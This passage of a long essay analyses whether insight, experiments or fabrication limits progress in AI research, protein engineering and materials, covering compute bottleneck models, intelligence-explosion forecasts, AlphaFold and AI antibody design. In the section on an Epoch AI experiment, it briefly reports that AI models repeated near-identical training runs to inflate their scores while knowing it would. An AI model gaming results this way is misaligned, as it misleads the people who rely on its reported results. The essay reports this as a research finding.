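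A higher hit rate can come from easier targets, a lower standard for success or candidates that closely resemble known ones. It can also come from selection so strict that it discards most of the good candidates, which matters if the field needs many different successes. Conversely, Scannell and Bosley show that when good existing treatments raise the standard for success, the same screening methods will seem to perform worse.

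Chance can also hide a real difference when the groups are small. To have an 80% probability of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, researchers need about 200 candidates in each group. A protein laboratory can test that many, but a team that makes a few quantum chips a year can't. The test is therefore easiest in fields where researchers can already run many trials.

### Serial depth

Serial depth is the number of rounds that have to happen one after another. To estimate it, researchers can list the trials behind a past result and mark which ones depended on an earlier answer. The longest chain of dependent trials gives the number of rounds. Multiplying that number by the shortest time each round could have taken, with no queues and plenty of money, gives the minimum time for that route to the result.

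Suppose a group spent ten years on 40 successive rounds of three months each. Looking back, only 12 of the rounds needed an earlier result, and the shortest possible round was six weeks. Running independent trials together would have shortened the work to three years, and faster rounds would have cut it further to the minimum of 72 weeks, about a seventh of the time the group took.

In an insight-limited field, a better-informed group could have skipped many of the rounds in the chain. In an experiment-limited field, few rounds are avoidable, and measurement takes up most of even the shortest round, as when researchers wait for mice to grow old. In a fabrication-limited field, production takes up most of the shortest round. A field that takes much longer than its minimum time can gain a lot from more capacity or better planning, while one close to the minimum needs a faster process or a route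 with fewer steps.

The depth depends partly on whether researchers can expand capacity to run more trials at once. A device with ten yes-or-no design choices takes ten rounds if they settle one choice at a time, but only one if they can make all 1,024 combinations at once. This is feasible for short pieces of DNA but not for aeroplanes.

Published histories make the chain look too short because papers leave out most dead ends. They can also make it look too long if researchers worked in sequence only because they had one machine.

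### Combining the tests

The tests can disagree, and counting how many favour each limit would be a mistake, because they measure different things. A better rule is to take the earlier formula for the time to a result, split each round into its parts and estimate how much time each improvement would save:

time = rounds × (thinking + making + measuring)

Time accounting gives the three times in the brackets, and the backlog shows how much of each is spent waiting. Foresight, stand-in quality and hit rate together suggest how many rounds better thinking could avoid. Serial depth shows how many rounds must remain and how short they can be. The binding constraint is the input whose realistic improvement would save the most time.

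Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with two weeks of thinking, six of making and two of measuring, or 100 weeks in total. Halving the time for making saves 30 weeks, and halving the time for measuring saves ten. If better choices could reduce the ten rounds to five, they would save 50 weeks, and the project is insight-limited even though making takes up most of each round. If they could only reduce the rounds to eight, they would save 20 weeks, and the project is fabrication-limited. At seven rounds, better choices would save the same 30 weeks as halving the time for making. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and his critics is about how many rounds better choices could save, which can't be worked out from the time record alone.

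The comparison is fair only if the improvements are about equally feasible, so they should cost about the same where possible. Halving the time in a foundry might cost a billion dollars, while halving the time for an analysis might take a software update.

Researchers can test whether fabrication or measurement is the limit by asking what would happen if a finished specimen arrived tomorrow. Fabrication is the limit if they had been waiting for the specimen and could measure it at once. Experiments are the limit if the specimen would have to wait for the instrument, or if the measurement itself takes months. A laboratory can try this by borrowing specimens from another group. Measurements made to get the specimen right count as fabrication, as when a crystal grower checks each crystal and adjusts the furnace. Measurements that test the idea behind the specimen count as experiments, even if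 they are made during fabrication.

If the step thought to limit a field has already become ten times cheaper and progress didn't speed up, the diagnosis is probably wrong. Results from deliberate changes, such as a trial of two selection methods or a loan of specimens, should count for more than records of queues and hours.

### Predictions for five fields

Applied to the general features of five fields, the rule gives the predictions below. Detailed cases could overturn any of them.

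| Field | Predicted limit | Main reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Insight for small trials, experiments for the largest | Trials run on computers and nobody has to make a specimen, but large trials need a great deal of computing power | Small trials that wrongly predict which methods work in large models, which would make experiments the limit throughout |
| Protein engineering | Insight for simple properties such as binding, experiments for effects in the body | Laboratories can make and test hundreds of designs side by side, but have poor stand-ins for patients | Hit rates for binding that stop rising well below 100% as prediction improves |
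| Materials | Fabrication | Computers can propose far more compounds than laboratories can make | Many finished samples waiting for measurement |
| Chip design | Insight during design and checking, fabrication once the design goes to the factory | Simulations predict the behaviour of digital circuits well, but a production run is slow and expensive | Frequent failures in finished chips that simulation did not predict |
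| Quantum hardware | Fabrication | Chips take weeks or months to make and days to cool | Finished chips waiting for refrigerators, or a better design that removes the need for many rounds |

The prediction for quantum hardware is the least certain, because it relies mostly on time accounting. The Princeton group made large gains by working out where its qubits were losing energy. If similar analysis could help other groups avoid most of their failed chips, the field would be limited by insight, despite its long waits for the foundry.

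## AI research: ideas or computing power

AI research falls between mathematics and laboratory science. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to grow crystals or wait for a foundry, and an AI agent can write the code, start the run and read the result. But testing an idea takes far more computing power than checking a proof. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it and compare that model with one trained the old way. DeBardeleben points out that even research done entirely on computers uses finite computing power.

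Computing power limits the experiments that AI researchers can run, so a shortage of it would make the field experiment-limited. Chips have to be manufactured, but research teams use them as equipment, like the refrigerator in a quantum laboratory, so fabrication is not a step in the research loop.

What limits AI research matters outside the field because of the feedback Yudkowsky described, in which AI improves AI. In the extreme case, called a software intelligence explosion, software would improve faster and faster while the number of chips stayed the same.

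### How far thinking can go on the same chips

Sceptics argue that a shortage of computing power would soon halt such an acceleration. Researchers can't tell by reasoning alone which training methods work, so they have to run experiments. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend most of their time waiting. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance would need more experiments than the last.

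The economic version of the argument uses the same type of formula as Jones's, with two inputs instead of a list of tasks:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, L is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems do, and K is the computing power available for experiments. All three equal 1 today. Here ρ is what Jones calls θ, and is unrelated to the correlation ρ used in drug screening.

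If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, the sum approaches ½, so Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, the limit is 2^5, or 32. The table gives the limit for other values of ρ, along with the speedup if a company had 30 copies of every researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speedup from 900 times the thinking | Limit with unlimited thinking |
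|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | None |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −1.2 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, based their sceptical case on a ρ of −0.4 from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Tom Davidson, who has argued that a software intelligence explosion is possible, replied that such estimates come from much smaller changes in inputs than the ones at issue. Economists' estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, and he thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, unlimited AI labour would still make progress about 30 times as fast. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as software improvements, within a year or less, equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training computation.

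One of Davidson's readers objected that the formula gives absurd results for the past. Since 2012 the computing power available for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs are in balance today, computing power must have been very scarce relative to research labour in 2012. Hiring 1% more researchers would then have sped up progress by only 0.01% to 0.02%, which is hard to believe of a period when small teams were making major advances. The formula also treats the inputs symmetrically, so applying it to researchers who had only an abacus would imply that no computer, however fast, could make their work more than six times as fast.

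Davidson accepted this as a reason to choose a ρ above −0.2, which raises the limit beyond 32. But he pointed out that the objection is much weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models, rather than on raw computing power. If a company's computing power and its largest model both grow 1,000-fold, it can run no more of these experiments than before.

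### Two ways of counting experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried both ways of counting on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected estimates of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and computing power between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method assumes that a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research it wants to do. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, it buys more computing power per employee, and the size of that response reveals the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

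ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is the computing power used for research, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of a unit of computation. In this version, σ was estimated at 2.58, so a 1% fall in the price of computation relative to wages went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee. On this estimate, computing power and thinking would be strong substitutes.

In the second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking brings no progress unless the company can also run more of these large experiments.

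The two versions differ because the models grew faster than computation got cheaper. If the price of computation falls to a tenth while the largest model needs 1,000 times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs 100 times as much. The first version uses the price of a unit of computation, so a company that spends a growing share of its money on chips seems to be replacing people with a cheaper input. The second uses the price of a full-sized experiment, so the same company seems to be paying ever higher prices for something it can't do without.

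Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. In a later post, Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that the debate rests on shaky data and that new experiments would help most.

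Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, software progress could explode on a fixed stock of chips, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find in this way, a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

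### What researchers and forecasters expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine the situation in the table, with 30 fast copies of every employee and computing power growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. In the formula, a speedup of 2 corresponds to a ρ of about −1 and a speedup of 20 to about −0.07, so their guesses cover most of the disputed range.

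The five interviewees disagreed mainly about how much better choices of experiment would help. One thought that people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that better researchers could run more of them. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research work, and Forethought found the interviewees through its own contacts.

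In August 2025 METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, published a pilot forecasting study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, forecast whether AI progress would become three times as fast. It would count as three times as fast if "effective compute" grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, so twice the computing power and algorithms that need half as much make a fourfold increase.

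The specialists gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When they assumed that AI systems had outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate rapidly, and they expected the fastest gains in work done after a model's main training. The measure includes both chips and software, so a threefold speedup in software alone might not meet it.

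### Work that has to happen in order

More chips would not remove every delay. Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual models overestimate how many researchers can usefully work at once. Two teams that do the same work produce no more than one, because a second copy of an idea is worthless. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements.

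Trammell therefore adds a second limit, which is the amount of research effort that existing tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine. Effort beyond that amount adds nothing useful. In an AI training run, many computations have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips raise throughput, but only faster chips or other technical advances reduce latency.

A large group of agents also has to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Agents have some advantages over people here, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without training. But they also tend to share biases, so a thousand copies may all try the same wrong approach.

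Whether this would prevent an explosion depends on how fast the tools for parallel work improve. If they keep up with the growth in the number of agents, the explosion isn't slowed. If they improve more slowly than the number of agents grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If they lag further, progress speeds up but doesn't accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

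### An attempt to rediscover a training method

Another Epoch AI experiment tested whether agents could come up with ideas themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), AI models had to invent a way to improve another model after its main training. The standard for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each worked without internet access and had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that trains most AI models, at a cost of thousands of dollars.

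On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and with the same training time it achieved only 15%, apparently because the model copied methods it already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results.

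This suggests that the models were limited more by their ideas than by the number of trials they could run, since they used part of a large budget on runs that could provide no new information. But Epoch AI did not vary the budget, so the experiment can't show what ten times as many GPU-hours would have achieved.

Besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble making a known idea work. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra built its method on a partial version of SDPO and got the best score, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. To make a known idea work, a researcher has to find out why a run failed and judge whether to continue. This also takes analysis and skill in choosing trials,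 so the results still point to insight, in the broad sense, as the limit. But they concern one method and a few models, and AI agents may lack skills that are common among human researchers.

The company Prime Intellect found a similar pattern in August 2026, when it gave several models a research task without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws its title's conclusion from two further case studies, and cautions that most reported successes involve tasks where a computer can easily verify the answer.

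### Faster research inside the companies

Agents that can't replace a researcher may still make one much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The twofold figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within a year. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

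METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but that finding does not cover the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more chips. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Without more computing power, AI would have had to make research labour about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. If computing power grew in step with labour, doubling both would have been enough, and labour would account for 55% of the gain. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives 44%, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

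OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for each human workday. If an agent's workday were as useful as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times as large, and Tadepalli's formula would give a speedup of about 2.2 times on the same chips.

An agent's workday is probably worth less than that. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer OpenAI figures, which show agents completing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI's researchers were each running a record number of experiments, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

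### Applying the seven tests

The researchers whom Forethought interviewed said that writing the code takes most of the time in a small experiment. Large experiments contain fewer bugs, because researchers have usually fixed them at a smaller scale, and most of the time is spent on the run itself. Coding agents therefore save a much larger share of the time in small experiments than in large ones.

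The backlog of experiments suggests that computing power is the limit. One of the five researchers said that experiments were already waiting for chips. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models. The number of GPUs assigned to that work fell by 59% in the following week, but other projects took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The company clearly had other experiments ready to run, though it didn't report how valuable they were.

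The recent speedup in coding helps show how much coding had limited AI research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimates that if the code was of the same quality, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree. If the pace of research did roughly double, coding had been limiting it, but other constraints kept research from speeding up as much as code output did.

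The best evidence on the hit-rate test comes from a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which gave participants different AI models and eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. Better thinking evidently helps with a small, well-defined problem, but the pilot measured active human time, which may leave out hours spent waiting for runs.

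The tests of foresight and serial depth settle little about whether ideas or computing power limits AI research. The failure to rediscover SDPO may be due to weak models rather than missing evidence. Serial depth is probably much lower than in biology, since a small run can finish within hours, but nobody has counted how many of the runs behind a major advance depended on the results of earlier ones.

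Forecasts depend most on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. If they predict it reliably, AI agents can do most of their research on a modest number of chips. Small experiments often are good predictors, which is why companies run so many of them. But one of Forethought's researchers gave the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tested the method only on small models could have discarded one of the most useful techniques in the field.

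The tests support the prediction that insight limits small-scale AI research and experiments limit the largest-scale work. Current agents relieve the shortage of coding labour much more than the shortage of good ideas, and as they improve, computing power will probably become the main limit in more of the field. The evidence is consistent with a roughly twofold speedup so far, partly due to extra chips. A further severalfold gain on the same chips is plausible, but a gain of tenfold or more would probably require small experiments to predict the results of large ones much better.

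## Protein engineering: how far prediction replaces screening

Protein engineers want computer models to save laboratory work, just as small experiments save AI researchers a lot of computing power when they predict what will happen in large models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Engineers look for a sequence of amino acids that does a specific job, such as attaching to a virus or speeding up a chemical reaction.

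Protein engineers usually work in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. *How to Design Antibodies* (Naughton, 2026) gives typical prices for finding a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target. Generating 50,000 designs for a target of about 400 amino acids costs $3,000 to $6,000 in computing. A contract laboratory then makes the best designs and measures how tightly they bind, for $119 to $215 each, so testing 50 costs about $6,000 to $11,000. The laboratory makes the proteins without living cells, a technique that GPT-5 made cheaper in an experiment with the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The laboratory results take a few weeks, much longer than the computing or the analysis.

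### Directed evolution

Directed evolution, the older way to improve a protein, needs many trials but little insight. Engineers copy a gene with random errors, put the copies into microbes and test the proteins that the microbes make. The best variant becomes the starting point for the next round. Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this method, used it to adapt subtilisin, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins, to an organic solvent that normally disables it. In the third round she found a variant that worked 256 times as well in the solvent as the original, because of a combination of ten mutations that nobody could have predicted.

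Engineers change proteins one step at a time because there are too many combinations to test. An enzyme of 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants with one amino acid changed and about 16 million with two. A laboratory that screens 1,000 variants a day could test all the single changes in six days, but testing all the pairs would take 44 years. Directed evolution therefore tends to miss changes that help only in combination, and it works well only if each test is quick and cheap.

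### What AlphaFold made nearly free

Designing a protein requires knowing what shape a sequence will fold into. Until recently, biologists usually had to measure that shape, which takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Most attempts failed. A large American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 obtained structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected (Mohnen and Gans, 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*).

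AlphaFold2 removed nearly all the work of determining a structure for many proteins. In a contest held every two years, teams predict structures that biologists have measured but not yet published. Up to 2016, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, which is about as accurate as an experiment. Google DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and had released more than 200 million a year later.

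This success depended on decades of laboratory work. AlphaFold2 learned from the structures that biologists had deposited in a public archive since the 1970s, from the sequences of related proteins in many species, and from its own most confident predictions. Replacing the archive's roughly 130,000 distinct protein structures would cost around $13 billion, at $100,000 each.

AlphaFold is also the clearest case of AI greatly speeding up one step in a longer research process. Hill and Stein found that biologists kept measuring structures at almost the same rate after its release, and many used the predictions to help interpret their measurements. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports that by early 2024, researchers started from an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the new X-ray structures of proteins without a similar solved structure.

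Basic research on proteins that had no measured structure before AlphaFold rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on proteins that already had one. But Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug experiments on the newly predicted proteins. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many such experiments secret. A plausible reason for the delay is that a protein's shape doesn't show whether blocking it would help a patient. Finding that out takes experiments in cells and animals, which AlphaFold did not speed up nearly as much.

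Studies have reached different conclusions about whether AlphaFold led biologists to work on proteins they had not studied before. Mohnen and Gans estimate that a protein with a fully usable prediction received 41% more measured structures than it would have without one. The increase came from proteins that biologists had already studied, and first structures of unsolved proteins did not become more common. This could make future AI systems worse at predicting unfamiliar proteins, because they will be trained on the structures that laboratories measure now.

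Google DeepMind (2025) cites a study in which researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more novel structures, and these were more likely to differ from known ones. The Innovation Growth Lab ran the study with Google DeepMind's support but kept control of the methods. The result may partly reflect who used AlphaFold, since productive laboratories tend to adopt new tools early.

### Chai-2 and the saving in trials

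Better structure prediction also helped engineers design new proteins, including antibodies, which the immune system uses to recognise invaders and drug companies use as medicines. Antibodies are hard to design because they bind their targets with flexible loops. In mid-2025, the company Chai Discovery announced Chai-2, an AI system that designs these loops from scratch.

Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) describes a test of the company's Chai-2 model on 52 proteins that commercial suppliers had in stock. The company excluded any protein that closely resembled one with a known antibody structure. It gave Chai-2 the structure of each target and up to four amino acids at a place where another protein naturally attaches. Chai-2 then designed and ranked antibody fragments, and the laboratory tested at most 20 per target.

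Of the 701 fragments tested, 109 bound, a hit rate of 16%. At least one fragment bound for 26 of the 52 targets. Going from design to result took under two weeks, including one day of computing. Earlier methods for designing antibodies from scratch rarely had hit rates above 0.1%, although Chai Discovery notes that the results are hard to compare directly because those methods had been tried on few targets.

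A laboratory has to test an average of 1,000 designs to find one binder at a hit rate of 0.1%, but between six and seven at Chai-2's rate, about 150 times fewer. At $119 per design, the cost per binder falls from $119,000 to less than $1,000.

These averages are misleading for any particular target. Chai Discovery tested about 13 designs per target. If every design had been equally and independently likely to bind, about 90% of the targets would have had at least one binder, but only half did. The successes were concentrated on easier targets, including one that all 15 designs bound. A laboratory with a difficult target may therefore find nothing, no matter how many similar designs it tests.

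The time saving is also much smaller than 150-fold, because laboratories that needed thousands of trials could run them together. For example, they could grow yeast cells that each display a different design and pick out the cells that stick to the target. If such a screen took three months, a two-week test would be about six times as fast.

### Later results and outside tests

Other companies soon reported similar or better results. Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* (2025) describes an AI system that found binders for all 16 of its main targets, taken from Chai-2's list. Four people did the work in under four weeks. *Precision at Every Scale* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a system from the South Korean company Galux. Anthropic's test of its Claude models, described earlier, used miniproteins, which are smaller and usually easier to design than antibodies. *Autonomous de novo protein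 binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) gives that test's results for each target.

| System | Molecules tested | Designs per target | Share that bound | Targets with a binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-2 | Antibody fragments | Up to 20 | 16% | 26 of 52 |
| JAM-2 | Small, llama-type antibodies and full-length antibodies | 45 of each | 39% and 18% | 16 of 16 |
| Galux's system | Full-length antibodies | 50 per binding site | 10.5% or 31.5%, depending on the threshold | 7 of 8 sites, by the strict threshold |
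| Claude with open-source design tools | Miniproteins | 30 per campaign | 27% | 14 of 15 |

The hit rates are not directly comparable because they depend on what counts as binding and how the target is prepared. Galux's rate triples when it counts weaker signals as binding. None of JAM-2's llama-type antibodies bound the target on which Chai-2 had a perfect hit rate. Nabla Bio points out that Chai Discovery used a version of that protein artificially joined in pairs, which can make weak binding look stronger. Without that target, Chai-2's overall hit rate would still be about 14%, so the objection hardly affects the main result.

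In a May 2026 update, Cha and colleagues compared the three antibody systems on nine shared targets. Galux found binders for eight, JAM-2 for five and Chai-2 for four. But Galux chose its own threshold for success and tested 50 designs per target, while Chai Discovery had tested at most 20.

Open competitions are a fairer test because one laboratory measures everyone's designs in the same way. In a competition to bind a protein on the surface of the Nipah virus, fewer than 10% of the designs succeeded, according to Naughton. BoltzGen, a leading open-source tool, had 1% of its designs succeed, compared with eight out of nine for Mosaic, a less widely used tool. No tool does best on every target, so a high average in a company's report is a poor guide to how well its tool will work on a new one.

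Results also varied between targets in Anthropic's test. On one target 72 of 90 designs bound, and on another none of 90 did. Claude's top-ranked designs bound 49% of the time, well above the average, and the laboratories didn't know the rankings. The computer scores therefore helped Claude choose between designs for the same target, but they barely predicted which targets would fail. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that only laboratory tests can show which targets will fail.

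### From a binder to a medicine

A protein that binds its target needs more work before it can be a drug. It may bind too weakly, since many studies count a design as a success at a binding strength too low for a medicine. Naughton writes that the most reliable way to strengthen a binder is to test many slightly altered versions, which is much like directed evolution.

A company also has to be able to manufacture the molecule, so the protein must be stable and must not clump or stick to unrelated molecules. Many AI-designed antibodies meet these requirements. More than half of the JAM-2 antibodies that Nabla Bio examined passed its four main tests of these properties. In a later study of Chai-2, *Drug-like antibody design against challenging targets with atomic precision*, over 86% of the full-length antibodies had profiles comparable to those of existing medicines.

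Laboratories still have to measure these properties, because computers don't predict them reliably. *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* describes a blind test in late 2025 in which 113 teams predicted five such properties for 80 antibodies. The models performed poorly enough that the organisers called for better-standardised data. The teams had only 246 antibodies to learn from, far fewer than the structures available to AlphaFold.

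Binding also doesn't guarantee the intended effect. An antibody can attach to a virus without stopping it from entering a cell. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* reports a competition that tested for an effect directly. Teams designed small proteins to help engineered immune cells recognise CD20, a protein found on some cancerous blood cells. Of the 12,000 designs, 707 (about 6%) made the immune cells multiply in response to CD20. The teams' hit rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%, so skill or choice of method apparently made a large difference even in this harder test.

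Safety is harder to establish. Chai Discovery tested 23 of its binders against two unintended targets each, and only one binder bound to either. But the human body makes about 20,000 basic kinds of protein, and nobody can test a new antibody against all of them. The immune system may also attack the drug. Animal studies can reveal some of these problems, but trials in patients have to check for the rest.

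A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. If AI cut the search for a binder from a year to a month in a 12-year project, the project would take only about 8% less time. AI could save much more time by helping companies avoid drugs that will fail, since about nine in ten candidates that enter clinical trials never reach the market. A high hit rate for binding is weak evidence that AI can identify those drugs, because many of them bound their targets well.

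AI may help more by making new kinds of drug possible. Nabla Bio used AI to design antibodies against two receptors embedded in the cell membrane, a class of target on which older methods often fail. Of the designs, 11.7% bound to the first receptor and 3.8% to the second.

### Why enzymes are harder

A binder has to fit its target, which structure prediction can estimate fairly directly. An enzyme also has to speed up a chemical reaction, and this depends on tiny movements of atoms and on the reaction's short-lived transition state. Changing a single amino acid in the active site of subtilisin can slow its reaction about a million-fold while barely altering its shape. A program that predicts only shape would predict nearly the same structure for both versions.

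Laboratory tests can also be misleading. Engineers often screen thousands of variants quickly by using a substitute chemical that changes colour when the enzyme acts on it. After several rounds of screening, the enzyme may work very well on the substitute but only moderately well on the chemical they care about.

The drug company Merck and the enzyme company Codexis wanted an enzyme to help manufacture the diabetes drug sitagliptin, but their starting enzyme did not act on the required chemical at all. Computer models helped the engineers enlarge its active site until it showed slight activity. Most of the improvement then came from eleven rounds of directed evolution, and the final enzyme had 27 mutations.

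AI can reduce the number of rounds of screening by learning from the variants already tested and predicting which ones to make next. This requires measurements of the target reaction, and a new reaction may have few or none.

### The seven tests on three tasks

The table applies the seven tests to finding a binder, improving an enzyme and producing a medicine. The enzyme entries are the least certain because they rely on general features of the work and a few well-known cases.

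| Test | Finding a binder | Improving an enzyme | Producing a medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time accounting | A day of computing, then up to two weeks in the laboratory | Mostly making and screening variants | Mostly animal studies and clinical trials |
| Backlog | Perhaps 50,000 designs generated for 50 tested | Millions of possible variants, few of them worth testing | Up to 4,500 proteins that drugs might act on, of which approved drugs target about 15% |
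| Past cheapening | Cheap structure prediction led to much higher hit rates | Cheaper DNA allowed larger screens, but projects still need several rounds | Cheap structure prediction has had no detectable effect on early drug experiments so far |
| Foresight | Existing structures contained enough information for many targets | Data on the desired reaction are often missing | Data on the effects in people are usually missing |
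| Stand-in quality | Good for ranking designs, poor for predicting which targets will fail | Weak for the speed of a reaction | Weak for benefits and side effects in patients |
| Hit rate | Roughly 10% to 40% in recent company tests | Low for random changes, most of which do nothing or do harm | About one in ten candidates that enter trials |
| Serial depth | Often one round | Several rounds, and eleven for sitagliptin | Laboratory and animal work, then usually three phases of trials |

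The search for binders was limited by insight until recently, because better designs made from existing data sharply cut the number of trials. For easy targets, faster production and measurement would now help more than better designs. Raising the hit rate from 16% to 100% would save a few hundred dollars per binder, but a laboratory would still need up to two weeks to make and test one design. The search for binders to hard targets is still limited by insight, since a laboratory can test 90 designs and find none that bind.

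Improving an enzyme is probably limited by experiments, though only by a narrow margin. Suppose a project needs eight rounds, each with one week of analysis, one of making variants and two of measuring them, for a total of 32 weeks. Halving the measurement time would save eight weeks, the same as avoiding two rounds. If AI could reliably save three or more rounds, choosing better variants would save more time than measuring them twice as fast. Saving that many rounds seems achievable for enzymes with plenty of data, but less so for new reactions.

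Experiments are the main limit on developing a medicine. Fabrication adds a smaller delay, since it has typically taken about a year to set up a cell line that makes an antibody reliably and produce the first batch for patients. Choosing the right protein to target might save more time than anything else, but the knowledge needed comes largely from slow experiments in cells, animals and people. A company that can find a binder in two weeks may still wait years to learn whether it picked the right target.

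## Materials: many predicted compounds, few made and used

Computers can now propose new inorganic crystals far faster than anyone can make them. These crystals include battery electrodes, magnets and most semiconductors. Chemists have no general method for making them, so each new compound needs its own recipe, and for many predicted compounds no recipe may exist. By contrast, a laboratory can make almost any protein by the same method, because a cell's machinery will assemble whatever sequence a gene encodes.

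### From a prediction to a product

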